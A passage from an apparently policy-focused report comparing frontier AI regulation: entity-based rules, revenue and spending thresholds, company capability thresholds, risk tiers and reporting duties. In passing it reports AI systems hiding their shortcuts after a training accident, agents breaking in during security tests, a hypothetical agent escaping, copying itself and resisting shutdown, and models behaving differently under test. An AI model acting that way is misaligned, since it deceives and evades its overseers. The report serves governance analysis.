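A compute threshold applies to one model at a time. An alternative is to regulate the company that makes the models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for "entity-based regulation", in which rules cover the few large businesses that build the most powerful systems and address all of those businesses' risky activities.

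### Why regulate the company

Some dangers have little to do with the properties of any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that guards a powerful training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds its own models. Another company might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages the company's safety systems.

Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A developer might have a very capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Testing either one alone might reveal little risk, but someone inside the company could connect them. Similarly, several hundred small models working in parallel might be very capable even if each took little compute to train.

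The events of 2026 support this argument, because nobody could have used a count of operations to predict the break-ins during security tests or Google's training accident.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates drugs mainly product by product, because a drug maker's later actions rarely make a pill it has already sold more dangerous. It regulates many financial firms as institutions, because a failure in a bank's processes can quickly make a safe product risky. A chatbot on a company's own servers is more like the bank's product, since its safety depends on filters, monitoring and security that the company must continually maintain. The comparison with banks is a poor guide to regulating open-weight models, which are more like pills.

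Regulating companies also avoids a problem of definition. A law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much fine-tuning makes an old model new. A law aimed at the company could instead require it to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities in its systems, however it divides them into models.

The other argument is about cost. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) points out that a company with plenty of revenue can hire lawyers and auditors, while a start-up has to take the money from product development. Appenzeller and Perault work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, so they have a financial interest in the conclusion, but the point is fair.

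### The tests in each rule

The American laws and proposals combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, which they offer only as an illustration, uses size alone.

| Rule and tier | Training compute | Size of the developer | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: frontier developer | Over 10^26 | No test | – |
| The same three states: large frontier developer | Over 10^26 | Gross revenue over $500 million | Preceding calendar year |
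| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | Over 10^26 | No test | – |
| FRONTIER Act: large | Over 10^26 | Gross revenue over $50 million **and** at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Preceding 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act: very large | Over 10^26 | Gross revenue over $5 billion **and** at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Preceding 36 months |
| Anthropic's proposal: covered developer | Over 10^25 | AI revenue over $500 million **or** AI research and development spending over $1 billion | One year |
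| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | No test | AI research and development spending over $1 billion | Last calendar year, or planned for this one |

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), legislators raised the state figure from $100 million to $500 million as a compromise with opponents. The final texts of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same figure, but New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

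All three states count gross revenue from any source, including the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control). A supermarket chain with sales of $2 billion a year would join the upper tier if it trained one model using more than 10^26 operations. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June counts only "AI-derived" revenue, which would exclude the supermarket chain. But it doesn't define the term, so a search company could dispute how much of its advertising income comes from AI.

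The dollar amounts in the FRONTIER Act are three-year totals. Averaged per year, the test for a large developer is about $17 million of revenue and $333 million of spending, and the test for a very large one is about $1.7 billion and $3.3 billion. The government would recalculate the totals on the first day of each month. Under the state laws, by contrast, a company that earned almost nothing last year and $3 billion this year stays in the lower tier until January.

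An earlier draft of the federal bill applied even its lowest tier only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A company funded by investors rather than revenue could have trained a frontier model without having any duties under the bill. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which is reportedly valued at $32 billion and has hardly any public information about its work. The FRONTIER Act drops the revenue test for the lowest tier, so such a company would have basic duties as soon as it began training a model above the compute threshold.

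### Three invented developers

The following examples show the effect of these tests, assuming that spending and revenue are steady from year to year and that all of the spending counts under every definition.

- A start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over 36 months it has earned $20 million and spent $6 billion on AI development, or $2 billion a year.
- A mid-sized firm has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It earns $300 million a year, all from AI, and spends $800 million a year on AI development.
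- A giant earns $50 billion a year, including $10 billion from AI, and spends $20 billion a year on AI development. Its largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations.

| Developer | State laws | FRONTIER Act | FRONTIER Act with "or" | FRONTIER Act at 10^25 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Large | Lowest tier | In scope |
| Mid-sized firm | Lower tier | Large | Large | Large | Out of scope |
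| Giant | No duties | No duties | No duties | Very large | In scope |

The start-up has spent six times the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a large developer, but it stays in the lowest tier because the Act also sets a revenue threshold, which it misses by $30 million. If meeting either threshold were enough, the start-up would move up a tier. Anthropic's proposal covers the start-up only because it lets a developer qualify on spending alone.

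The giant spends ten times as much as the start-up each year, but no size test applies to it until it trains a model above 10^26 operations. If the threshold were 10^25, it would go straight to the top tier. This case is realistic, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below 10^26.

Anthropic's proposal is stricter than the other rules for two of the companies and more lenient for the third. The mid-sized firm has a model trained with well over 10^26 operations, but it falls below both the revenue and spending thresholds, so it would have no duties under the proposal. The EU's presumption of systemic risk does not depend on the developer's size, so it would apply to all three.

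### Revenue or spending

Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act but says its top tier has a loophole because a company must meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything. King would make meeting either threshold enough. If Congress changed only the top tier, a company without revenue would stay in the lowest tier until it had spent $10 billion, then skip the middle tier and move to the top.

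Using "or" also has a drawback, because it would add to the top tier any big business that tried training a frontier model. At the rental prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. If the supermarket paid for one, its $6 billion of sales over three years would make it a very large frontier developer, in the same tier as the leading AI companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the top tier as written would contain roughly five companies.

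A test based only on development spending would solve both problems, because it would cover the research company and leave the supermarket in the lowest tier. Spending also better indicates the dangers of internal use, because a company that spends billions on development probably has very capable models internally, whether or not it sells them.

Revenue tracks the risk of widespread disruption, since a company with high AI revenue usually has many users and a flaw in its model could disrupt thousands of businesses at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the largest developers to systemically important banks for this reason. But revenue is a poor guide to the risk of a biological attack, which might require only one capable user.

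Appenzeller and Perault object to spending tests because small developers raise large sums to compete with the giants. That is a good objection to the $100 million threshold on training costs that they criticise, but a weak one to a threshold of $1 billion a year. The invented start-up could afford compliance costs of $5 million a year, which would take three-quarters of its revenue but only 0.25% of its development budget.

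They also suggest that a revenue threshold as high as the $100 billion in a Texas bill would probably separate start-ups from large companies. But it could exempt a leading laboratory whose only business is AI.

Spending is harder to verify than revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts money "attributable to" developing, training, securing or evaluating AI, however the company treats it in its accounts. But the same chips can train models at night and serve customers during the day, so an auditor would have to check how the company divided their cost between the two uses. A company that spent $14 billion on chips over three years would reach the top tier if it assigned 75% of the cost to development ($10.5 billion), but not if it assigned 70% ($9.8 billion).

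### Splitting up a company

A developer might try to avoid a size test by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have dealt with this for decades, and that so few firms are at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. The state laws count all companies under direct or indirect common control together, which should defeat the simplest schemes.

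The FRONTIER Act is less carefully worded. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is related to it through that intermediary. Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns its AI laboratory directly, so a large parent could argue that its revenue doesn't count towards its subsidiary's total. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could correct it with a few words.

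Real partnerships are harder to classify than shams because none of these texts defines control. If a technology company owns 40% of a laboratory and supplies all its chips, lawyers could argue either way about whether to combine their revenue.

### Open-weight developers with little revenue

A developer that gives its model away may earn little from it and so fall below a revenue threshold. This is less likely if the developer belongs to a large company with another business, because the state laws count the whole group's revenue. The spending half of Anthropic's test would also cover such a company, even if its AI earned nothing.

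The gap is widest for an independent laboratory that releases open weights and is funded by investors. It would stay in the lower tier under the state laws, however capable its model. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower revenue threshold of $50 million over three years, which a laboratory with a modest paid service would probably exceed, though it would also have to spend $1 billion to be covered. The gap is larger at the top tier, where a laboratory that spent $12 billion and earned $4 billion over three years would not be subject to the most demanding duties.

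Many open-weight developers are also outside the United States. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the state laws as applying to any developer whose models people in those states can use. The laws would then cover nearly every major developer, but a state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a foreign laboratory with no American office or customers.

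### Small companies with dangerous models

The most serious objection is that a small company can release a dangerous model. The lowest tiers of the American rules partly address this because they have no size test, but they cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A small model distilled from a stronger one, like the 30-billion-parameter example in the previous section, would cost about $2.5 million in computing at the same rental prices. Its developer could be far below every threshold in the table.

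Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based rules may not be enough if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer. They argue that strict controls on who may own or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They therefore favour heavy investment in making infrastructure harder to attack.

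They still think large developers would need their own rules, because new dangers will tend to appear first at the frontier. If a dangerous ability takes a $140 million training run today and algorithmic efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, the same ability would cost about $4 million in two years. Rules for large developers could help a government learn of the danger during those two years, but they would not stop a small company from training a model with the same ability afterward.

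## Tiers set by what a model can do

A small company can distil a cheap model from a stronger one and stay below every threshold for compute, revenue and spending. A tier based on capability could still cover that model, regardless of who built it or what it cost. AI companies already sort their own models by capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of these companies had capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds but lets the developers choose the levels.

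### Building one biological threshold

Several companies have a threshold for models that could help someone with little training make a known biological weapon. To set one, a developer first describes how the harm could happen. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta seeks to prevent known, medium-impact weapons from spreading to people of low or moderate skill. Its "threat scenario" is a small group gaining enough scientific ability to complete complex laboratory work. Meta then lists model abilities that would make the scenario possible, such as doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality and skill at explaining technical material to non-experts.

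Meta includes an outcome in its framework only if it can define a scenario that testers can simulate. This keeps the framework practical but excludes dangers that nobody knows how to simulate, however serious. Meta lists some of these dangers separately for further research.

The developer next looks for the bottleneck, the stage where attackers are most likely to fail and a model could help. In the hypothetical biological attack described earlier, the chance of success was 50% for planning and 5% for production. Help at a stage with success chance p can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p, so perfect help could at most double it at the planning stage but could multiply it by 20 at the production stage. The threshold should therefore concern production. A threshold for planning would restrict many models that barely change the risk.

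Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. "Novice" here means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, not a complete beginner. "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The framework doesn't quantify "meaningful", so if a model raised a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether it had met the threshold.

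Designing the tests is harder still. Question sets are cheap and quick, so a developer can run them on every version of a model. Trials with novices come closer to the threshold's actual wording, but they need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

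participants. The largest laboratory trial so far had enough people to detect the rise it planned for, but hardly any of them finished. To detect a doubling from 5% to 10%, it would have needed about 430 people in each group, or more than five times as many as it recruited. No developer is likely to run a trial of that size for each new model.

So the developer has to act on weaker evidence, with a margin for error. Let M be the cost of treating a dangerous model as safe, F the cost of restricting a harmless model, and p the probability that the model is over the threshold. Restricting the model is better when

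p > F / (F + M)

If failing to safeguard a model that needs it is 50 times as bad as safeguarding one that doesn't, the developer should apply the safeguards once the probability that the model needs them passes about 2%. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned roughly like this in 2025, when they put stronger protections against biological misuse on models without proof that the models needed them.

Finally, crossing the threshold has to trigger specific requirements. At OpenAI, a High model needs security controls during development and effective safeguards against misuse before release. For this biological threshold, the safeguards would include filters on dangerous requests, monitoring of accounts and protection of the weights. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each danger threshold with a measurable target for the safeguards. A policy might require, for example, that the filters on a High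 model stop 99% of a set of expert attempts to bypass them. Without such a target, a company could satisfy its policy with a filter that hardly works, and it may be tempted to because safeguards are expensive. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring in August 2026 at about 20%.

### How four companies' levels differ

Four leading developers' levels for biological capability look similar at first. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

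| Company and version | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 (in force in December 2025) | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it | Substantially improves the weapons work of a moderately resourced state that already has experts |
| OpenAI, 2 | High: enables novices to create a known biological or chemical threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carries out the whole process without people when connected to equipment |
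| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
| Meta, 2 | High: deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Critical: further development could do so, or release would uniquely enable a scenario and nothing can reduce the risk enough in that setting |

Anthropic's 2026 documents separate known weapons from novel ones, which brings Anthropic's levels closer to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's threshold is unusual because it includes expected harm, though without defining how much harm counts as severe.

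Meta's levels depend partly on how the company plans to release the model. Suppose a model could uniquely enable one of Meta's scenarios, but filters on Meta's servers reliably stop it from doing so. The model might be rated High if Meta offered it as a closed service, but the same model could be rated Critical if Meta wanted to publish the weights, because users could then remove the filters. Taking release plans into account is sensible, and a threshold based only on ability doesn't do it.

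The same label can mean different things at different companies. At Microsoft, a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make a known weapon is Critical, its top level. OpenAI reserves Critical for novel threats and for models that can carry out the whole process on their own, so help for novices with a known weapon is only High. If two companies each release a "High" model, readers can therefore infer very little from the label about which is more dangerous.

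The companies also watch for different dangers. Of the four, only Google DeepMind had a threshold for harmful manipulation. Meta counts large-scale fraud as a catastrophic outcome, so its framework could cover the 5,000 unconnected fraudsters whose thefts fall outside the American legal definitions. For loss of control, Meta concentrates on two failures that many paths to disaster would share: losing the ability to judge a model's safety before release, and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards. This approach suits the evidence from 2026. Google's training accident, which taught a model not to mention its shortcuts, was a small failure of the second kind.

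### The promise to pause

A capability threshold constrains developers most if they must stop development when they can't provide the matching safeguards. In December 2025, eight of the twelve policies, including Anthropic's and Meta's, had conditions for halting development.

Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models, and less careful developers would set the pace. It also considered some safeguards for higher levels too demanding for one company to achieve without government help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published risk reports.

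Critics say Anthropic warns about a race while removing a limit that would have slowed its own work. In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for misuse. If a rival will release an equally capable model in four months, a year's pause prevents at most four months of added danger, because attackers can then use the rival's model. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. A reckless agent does damage because of its own faults, which a rival's release doesn't correct. OpenAI acted alone when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and this protected its users from that model's faults regardless of what other companies were selling. Anthropic could have kept a unilateral promise for agents that fail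 safety tests and made only its promise on misuse depend on what rivals do.

Meta softened its language too. In its earlier framework, Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached the critical level if it could not make the model safe. Version 2 drops those words from the corresponding sentence. Development may go ahead only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta's own executives decide what is acceptable. Meta became stricter in one respect. A model now reaches the High level if it would substantially contribute to a scenario, even if other tools could do the same.

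### Tiers that state how likely and how bad

A capability threshold specifies what a model can do, but not how much harm is likely to follow. A true risk tier covers both the likelihood of a harm and its severity. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommends setting tiers by likelihood and severity wherever the numbers are good enough. In its example, a 1% chance of serious harm and an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm might both be acceptable, while chances of 5% and 95%, respectively, might not be.

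Other dangerous industries already use explicit limits on risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation rules set a limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

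Suppose that the annual chance of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people is 0.1%, and that a new model would raise it to 0.3%. The model adds

(0.003 − 0.001) × 100,000 = 200

expected deaths a year. If a safeguard blocks 90% of the uplift, the model adds 20. The remaining increase in the chance of an attack is 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. That is twice the British limit for a nuclear plant, and the limit is for a risk of death, not a risk of 100,000 deaths. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much risk could remain behind a safeguard that looks good on paper.

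The calculation also shows the combined effect of several companies. If ten developers each released a model that added 20 expected deaths, and the risks simply added up, the total would be back to 200. In practice the total would probably be lower, since an attacker needs only one good model. Still, no company's framework limits the total, and Caputo and colleagues point out that society bears the combined risk.

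### How uncertain inputs move the tier

Suppose a regulator sets four tiers by added expected deaths per year: tier 1 for fewer than 10, tier 2 for 10 to 99, tier 3 for 100 to 999, and tier 4 for 1,000 or more. Small changes in the assumptions would put the same model in very different tiers.

| Assumption changed | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 (tier 3) | 20 (tier 2) |
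| Model raises the annual chance only to 0.12% | 20 (tier 2) | 2 (tier 1) |
| Model raises the annual chance to 1.3% | 1,200 (tier 4) | 120 (tier 3) |
| Attack kills a million people | 2,000 (tier 4) | 200 (tier 3) |
| Safeguard blocks 40% of the uplift | 200 (tier 3) | 120 (tier 3) |
| Safeguard blocks 99% of the uplift | 200 (tier 3) | 2 (tier 1) |

The result after safeguards depends on three estimates: the added chance of an attack, the number of deaths, and the share of the uplift that gets past the safeguard. If each could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 3^√3, or 6.7. The central estimate of 20 then becomes a range from about 3 to 134, which covers three of the four tiers. A factor of 3 is optimistic for biology. The laboratory trial addressed only one part of one estimate, and its results were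 consistent with anything from a modest fall in success to a rise of more than double.

Two models can also have the same expected harm even though much less is known about one of them. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people. A model known to raise the chance of an attack by 0.2 percentage points adds 200 expected deaths. So does a model with an 80% chance of adding nothing and a 20% chance of adding a full percentage point. A regulator should treat them differently, because a better test could show that the second model adds no risk or that it adds five times the average.

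Numerical tiers can still be useful, because writing down the estimates shows which one matters most and lets critics dispute a particular number instead of the word "meaningful". But if a law imposed heavy duties at 100 expected deaths and not at 99, developers would have an incentive to adjust their assumptions until their estimate fell below the threshold.

Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a better place to start than biology. Attacks are common, many victims already report them, and small harms will probably appear before large ones, so analysts can correct their estimates as they go. Where risks can't be estimated reliably in numbers, the memo recommends tiers based on scenarios. The full scenario would define the top tier, and parts of it would define the lower ones. For example, if the full scenario was an agent that escaped its test environment, copied itself and resisted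 shutdown, escape alone might put a model in a middle tier. The memo recommends capability thresholds only as a last resort, for risks that developers can't describe even in scenarios.

The memo also proposes weighing a model's benefits once researchers can measure them properly, which may take a long time. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works badly when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to price.

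The EU's Code of Practice takes a middle position. Developers who sign it must define tiers for each systemic risk in terms of capabilities, and they may add estimates of risk or a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. This last condition is demanding when a model has already reached the top tier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two levels, and Astra has already reached the higher one, Critical, for cybersecurity. A developer in that position would need to define a new level above Critical and describe what it would consider worse.

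### When models pass every test

Easy tests are mainly useful when models fail them, because failure is good evidence that a model is safe. A model that can't answer basic questions about virology is very unlikely to guide a novice through making a weapon. Passing the same test is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because the novice would still have to make the weapon.

That period is over for many of the dangers the tiers cover. OpenAI's models went from "medium" on its old biological scale with o1-preview in 2024 to High with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra already scores far above specialists on the virology test, so a higher score from its successor would be weak evidence that the successor can help design a novel weapon. For the higher biological levels, developers need to test what experts can do with a model, and those tests are slow, expensive and sometimes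 too dangerous to run.

Cybersecurity thresholds can also be hard to measure. One of Meta's applies to models that can automatically find and exploit flaws that a team of experts would need a month or more to find, and do so in much less time or for much less money. This is much more precise than "meaningful assistance", but few of AISI's hacking tasks take an expert even a full working day, so its tests fall far short of a month of teamwork. If nobody can measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, the threshold won't trigger anything until an incident shows that it has.

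Caputo and colleagues add that models have "jagged" abilities, strong at some tasks and weak at others that look easier. A model might fail a test of basic laboratory planning and still be excellent at the step where attackers usually get stuck.

Once a model has passed tests for dangerous abilities, its developer can no longer argue that it is too weak to be dangerous and has to rely on safeguards or on evidence that the model will behave well. Tiers based on ability then distinguish less and less between frontier models, since they are all at or near the top. The models differ in how well each company's filters, monitoring and security work, which most frameworks describe much less precisely than the dangers.

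### Grades for the company frameworks

The most detailed evidence on the quality of these documents comes from a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. The graders supported each of their 780 scores with quotations and reasons, then weighted the criteria and grouped them into four areas. The "best available" column shows what a company would score if it matched its strongest rival on each criterion.

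| Area | Median score | Best available |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation: measuring risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The largest gap is in governance, which is encouraging because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any new science. Yet the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Meta has since created a Director of Alignment and Risk, but the post isn't independent because the director works under the Chief AI Officer and either of them can approve a release.

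Even the highest scores for analysis were low, which is more worrying for risk tiers. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside the usual list. Phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" often appeared where a company would have to do something costly, such as pausing development. The study also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear explanation.

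The graders scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and another team might have scored the same text differently. SaferAI also based its criteria largely on its own risk management framework, so a company with a sound but unusual approach would lose marks. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since. But the finding about risk tolerance is easy to check by reading the thresholds, and the versions compared above still contain no probabilities.

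### The missing common baseline

Even if every company used numbers, their results would be hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers measured added risk against different baselines: human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

For biological weapons, the companies may be closer to agreeing on a baseline than this suggests. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Meta with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. These baselines are nearly the same, and a regulator could choose one without much disruption. Meta's would change slightly as ordinary search engines and laboratory equipment improve.

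Even with a common baseline, someone would have to decide how much added risk to accept. Caputo and colleagues call this a political question that governments have so far left to the companies. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) put "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first among ten gaps in British policy. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026), so no one outside the arrangement could use it as a baseline.

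### Senator Kelly's hazard scale

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wants the government itself to set hazard levels for AI models. According to his news release on Targeted News Service, he issued *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy plan rather than a bill, on November 17, 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would together set the levels and the safeguards each one requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with an implementation plan. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check the safeguards.

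Three other federal proposals, a revised FRONTIER Act and two newer texts, would give the job to a single new regulator in the Commerce Department, which would set up evaluations of advanced models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A single regulator could move faster and would be easier to hold responsible, but Kelly's plan would bring in people who know things that a commerce official doesn't, such as which groups have tried to obtain pathogens and what stopped them. Meta concedes in its framework that its own analysis of some catastrophic risks has to involve government officials with that kind of knowledge.

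To write the levels, the agencies would need answers to at least five questions.

| Question | What the agencies could start from | Prospects within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Who might attack, and where do they get stuck? | Intelligence and public health expertise, much of it secret | Good enough for a first version |
| Which tests separate one level from the next? | Question sets, novice trials at a computer, simulated networks | Fair for the lower levels, poor for the highest |
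| How well do safeguards resist a determined attacker? | Refusal tests and companies' own attempts to break their filters | Partial |
| How does a model behave when nobody is watching? | The 2026 break-ins and a few simulations based on them | Poor |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Limits in aviation and nuclear power | A political choice that research can't settle |

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critical markup of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, warns that evaluation methods and measures of loss of control don't exist yet, and that OpenAI's plan condenses "a multi-year build into single sentences." The same objection applies to Kelly's plan, which has fewer details, and gives a reason to doubt the six-month deadline. Recruiting participants, running a single laboratory trial and analysing the results could take the agencies most of that time.

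Six months is probably long enough to write provisional levels for biology and cybersecurity, because the agencies could start from the thresholds that companies already use, choose one baseline and replace the vaguest words with test results. It is much too short to develop a mature scale, so the agencies could give the first version an expiry date to prevent it from becoming a permanent standard as models become more capable.

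Loss of control would be the hardest risk to fit into levels based on ability. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 but took severely harmful actions far less often in Anthropic's simulations. A scale based only on ability would put Mythos 5.1 at the same level as Mythos 5 or higher, and would not reflect the difference in behaviour that mattered in the break-ins. Testing the levels against real incidents, as Kelly requires, would reveal this flaw. The levels for agents would therefore have to include how a model behaves, as the EU's Code already allows, even though testers can't yet measure behaviour well in a model that suspects it is being tested.

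If the government publishes a precise biological threshold, developers learn what to test for, but attackers also learn which abilities the government considers most dangerous. Meta leaves the detailed steps of its threat scenarios out of its framework because it is still working out how to balance transparency and security. The agencies could publish the levels and the required safeguards while keeping the test questions secret, which would also make it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

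## What each tier requires

Senator Kelly's plan would attach specific safeguards to each hazard level. The laws already passed prescribe far fewer specific safeguards. They mostly require a developer to write its own safety rules, follow them and report what happens. The upper tier carries more of these duties.

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue starts training a model this month using 2 × 10^26 operations, and plans to sell it in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. It falls in the upper tier in all four. The EU's and California's rules already apply, and New York's rules and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027.

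### From training to release

The company doesn't need anyone's permission to start. In the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. California requires no such notice, but the company must already have a published framework. From January, it must also register in New York and Illinois before it develops or operates a frontier model there. If it is privately held, it must name everyone who owns 5% or more. It also pays a share of the state office's costs. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company of this size.

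All three states require a company's framework to cover nearly the same ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. California and Illinois ask how the company "approaches" each topic. New York asks for a detailed account of how the company "handles" it, so a lawyer could argue that New York demands more. But in all three states, the company chooses its own tests, decides what level of capability counts as dangerous, and sets its own security standard.

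The EU AI Act makes testing a legal duty in itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, lists four duties for models with systemic risk: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. The voluntary Code of Practice supplies details that the Act leaves out. A developer that signs the Code must use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or no qualified evaluator is available. A developer that doesn't sign still has the four duties, but must find another way to show that it meets them.

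While the company uses the model only internally, it must send each state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months, though it can propose another schedule. These summaries are confidential, and a state may first learn about an unreleased model from them.

At release, any frontier developer must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that such reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. The laws largely deal with this by letting a company redact both, as long as it explains the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. Under the EU's Code, a company gives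 the regulator its full framework and model report, and publishes summaries only where they help to reduce the risk.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| **Notice or registration** | Notice within two weeks | None | Registration every two years | Registration every year |
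| **Framework** | Sent to the regulator (Code) | Published | Published | Published |
| **Testing** | Required by the Act | Set by the company's framework | Set by the company's framework | Set by the company's framework |
| **Security of weights** | Required by the Act | Set by the company's framework | Set by the company's framework | Set by the company's framework |
| **Outside check** | Evaluators, with exceptions (Code) | Optional | Optional | Yearly compliance audit |
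| **Incident reports** | 2 to 15 days (Code) | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Largest fine** | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Incidents and fines

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. (The normal deadline in Illinois is 72 hours, according to the bill and the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). CSIS mistakenly gives 15 days.) The EU's Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

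The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Suppose a thief copies a company's model weights. The EU's Code would probably give the company five days to report the theft as a serious cybersecurity breach. The state laws would not require a report until the theft resulted in death or bodily injury, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours whether or not anyone was hurt.

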